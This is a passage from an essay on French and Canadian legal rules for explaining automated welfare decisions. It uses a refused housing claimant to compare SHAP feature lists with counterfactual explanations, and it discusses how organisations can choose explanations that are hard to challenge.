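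An agency might also argue that the phrase "where applicable" (*le cas échéant*) excuses it from giving weights that do not exist. Etalab (2020), the French government's data office, lists the parameters and their weighting without that qualification in its slides for administrations. Even if the phrase does excuse the agency from giving weights, the agency must still give the claimant the parameters, the data and the operations, so a list of only the top three features would not be enough.

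The penalty for non-compliance also varies. According to Etalab, a fully automated decision has been void since 1 July 2020 if it lacks the required notice that an algorithm was involved. However, the CCSP's *Fiche d'analyse de la décision* (2020), a summary from the French parking tribunal, reports that in a case decided six weeks before the rule took effect, the lack of such a notice on a parking charge in Lyon affected neither the validity of the procedure nor the debt. Because the newer rule applies to the notice, a decision that includes one is not automatically void if the agency later explains the weighting badly.

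### Canada's separate requirement for a justification

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an instruction to federal departments, not a statute. It covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that decide alone, and its requirements increase with the expected impact. Since a 2023 revision, a department using any but the lowest-impact systems has had to send a plain-language explanation whenever it refuses a benefit or service. The explanation must describe the system's role, the data and their sources, the criteria and operations used, and the output, along with any information the person needs to interpret that output. It must also justify the decision, including the principal factors behind it, and mention ways to challenge it where appropriate.

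A top-three list could supply the principal factors if the agency also states whether each one raised or lowered the score. The directive treats these factors as only part of the justification. To justify refusing the housing claimant, the agency would also have to explain why a household four points below the cut-off should not get a place, and it cannot take that reason from the model.

### What the claimant still does not know

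The letter lists the three features with the largest SHAP values but doesn't mention that two of them raised the claimant's score. Her moves brought her closer to getting a place, but she could easily conclude from the letter that the agency refused her partly because she had moved too often.

Suppose she has moved three times but the agency recorded only two. Correcting the record would raise her score from 31 to 35 and get her a place. The letter gives her little reason to check it, since address changes come second on the list and seem likely to count against her. The GDPR gives her a separate right to see her data, which would show the two recorded moves, but she still would not know that a third would reverse the decision.

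Arrears come first on the list, so she might borrow money to clear them before she applies again, but that would leave her score at 31. The feature with the largest attribution is neither the most useful one to correct in her records nor a useful one for her to change.

If the agency explained truthfully what would have changed the result, it would have to tell the claimant that she could have got a place by owing a second month's rent. That would be awkward, and the agency may fear that some applicants will stop paying rent to qualify. But the explanation would also give claimants a reasonable objection to the scheme, which is meant to prevent evictions but helps people like her only after their debts have grown. Claimants can't see the grounds for this objection in the importance list because it doesn't show the threshold.

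This kind of account can also go out of date if the agency resets the cut-off each month. The agency would need to give the date and explain that the result depends partly on who else applies.

The letter also does not explain the choices the agency made before it scored her, such as what to predict and how many places to fund. She would not learn whether another equally accurate model would have accepted her, and none of the provisions discussed here expressly requires the agency to disclose this.

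### When the explainer and the claimant want different things

The discussion so far has assumed an agency that is trying to explain itself honestly. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations computed after the fact are unsuited to the law's transparency aims when the explainer and the person affected have opposed interests, as a lender and a refused borrower often do.

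Unlike a developer looking for a fault, who benefits from an accurate explanation, an organisation defending a refusal benefits from one that is hard to challenge. The organisation also chooses the model, the explanation method and the method's settings. Different choices give different explanations, and the borrower has no agreed true explanation to compare with the one she receives. For example, the housing agency could report her address changes as +2 or −2 depending on which comparison group it chose, and both calculations would be correct. People can also manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on.

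Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator with enough access to check the explanations would have little need for them, because it could examine the model directly. The reporters who obtained Rotterdam's model examined it that way.

CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet shows that an explanation may reveal little to someone who cannot check it. After the company's assessment led to a refusal, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. The ruling does not establish that the company meant to mislead her, but she could not have used that information to contest the actual assessment.

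Bordt and colleagues' argument is strongest against attributions such as SHAP values. Whether the claimant's address changes count as +2 or −2 depends on a choice that she cannot show to be wrong. By contrast, the statement "with three changes of address, you would have had a place" is either true or false, and a court or data protection authority that had obtained the model could check it by running the model once. The agency could still be selective, for example by telling her about the second month of arrears but not the third move, so the court or authority would need to test several changes to the inputs itself.

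An imperfect explanation may also be better than none. The claimant learns from the letter that address changes affected her score, and she has three entries to check. Even a basic explanation could have corrected some of the false beliefs that call workers in Allegheny County formed about their tool. A written reason also gives the claimant something to hold the agency to if it later defends the refusal on different grounds.

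That case weakens if the explanation sends her in the wrong direction. She may spend the time allowed for an appeal arguing about her arrears, or take out a loan to clear them, when she could have been asking the agency to correct its record of her moves. An agency should therefore compare the list with the best letter it could reasonably send, not only with silence. In this case, the letter could read:

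"We refused your application because it scored 31 points and we accepted scores of 35 or more this month. Software made this decision, and nobody reviewed your file. Our records show one month of rent arrears, two changes of address in the past two years, and a low income. Three changes of address, or arrears of two months or more, would have given you a place. If any of these entries is wrong, you can ask us to correct it and reconsider your application."

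An agency whose model consists of 500 trees could write the same letter by running the model again with each entry changed.
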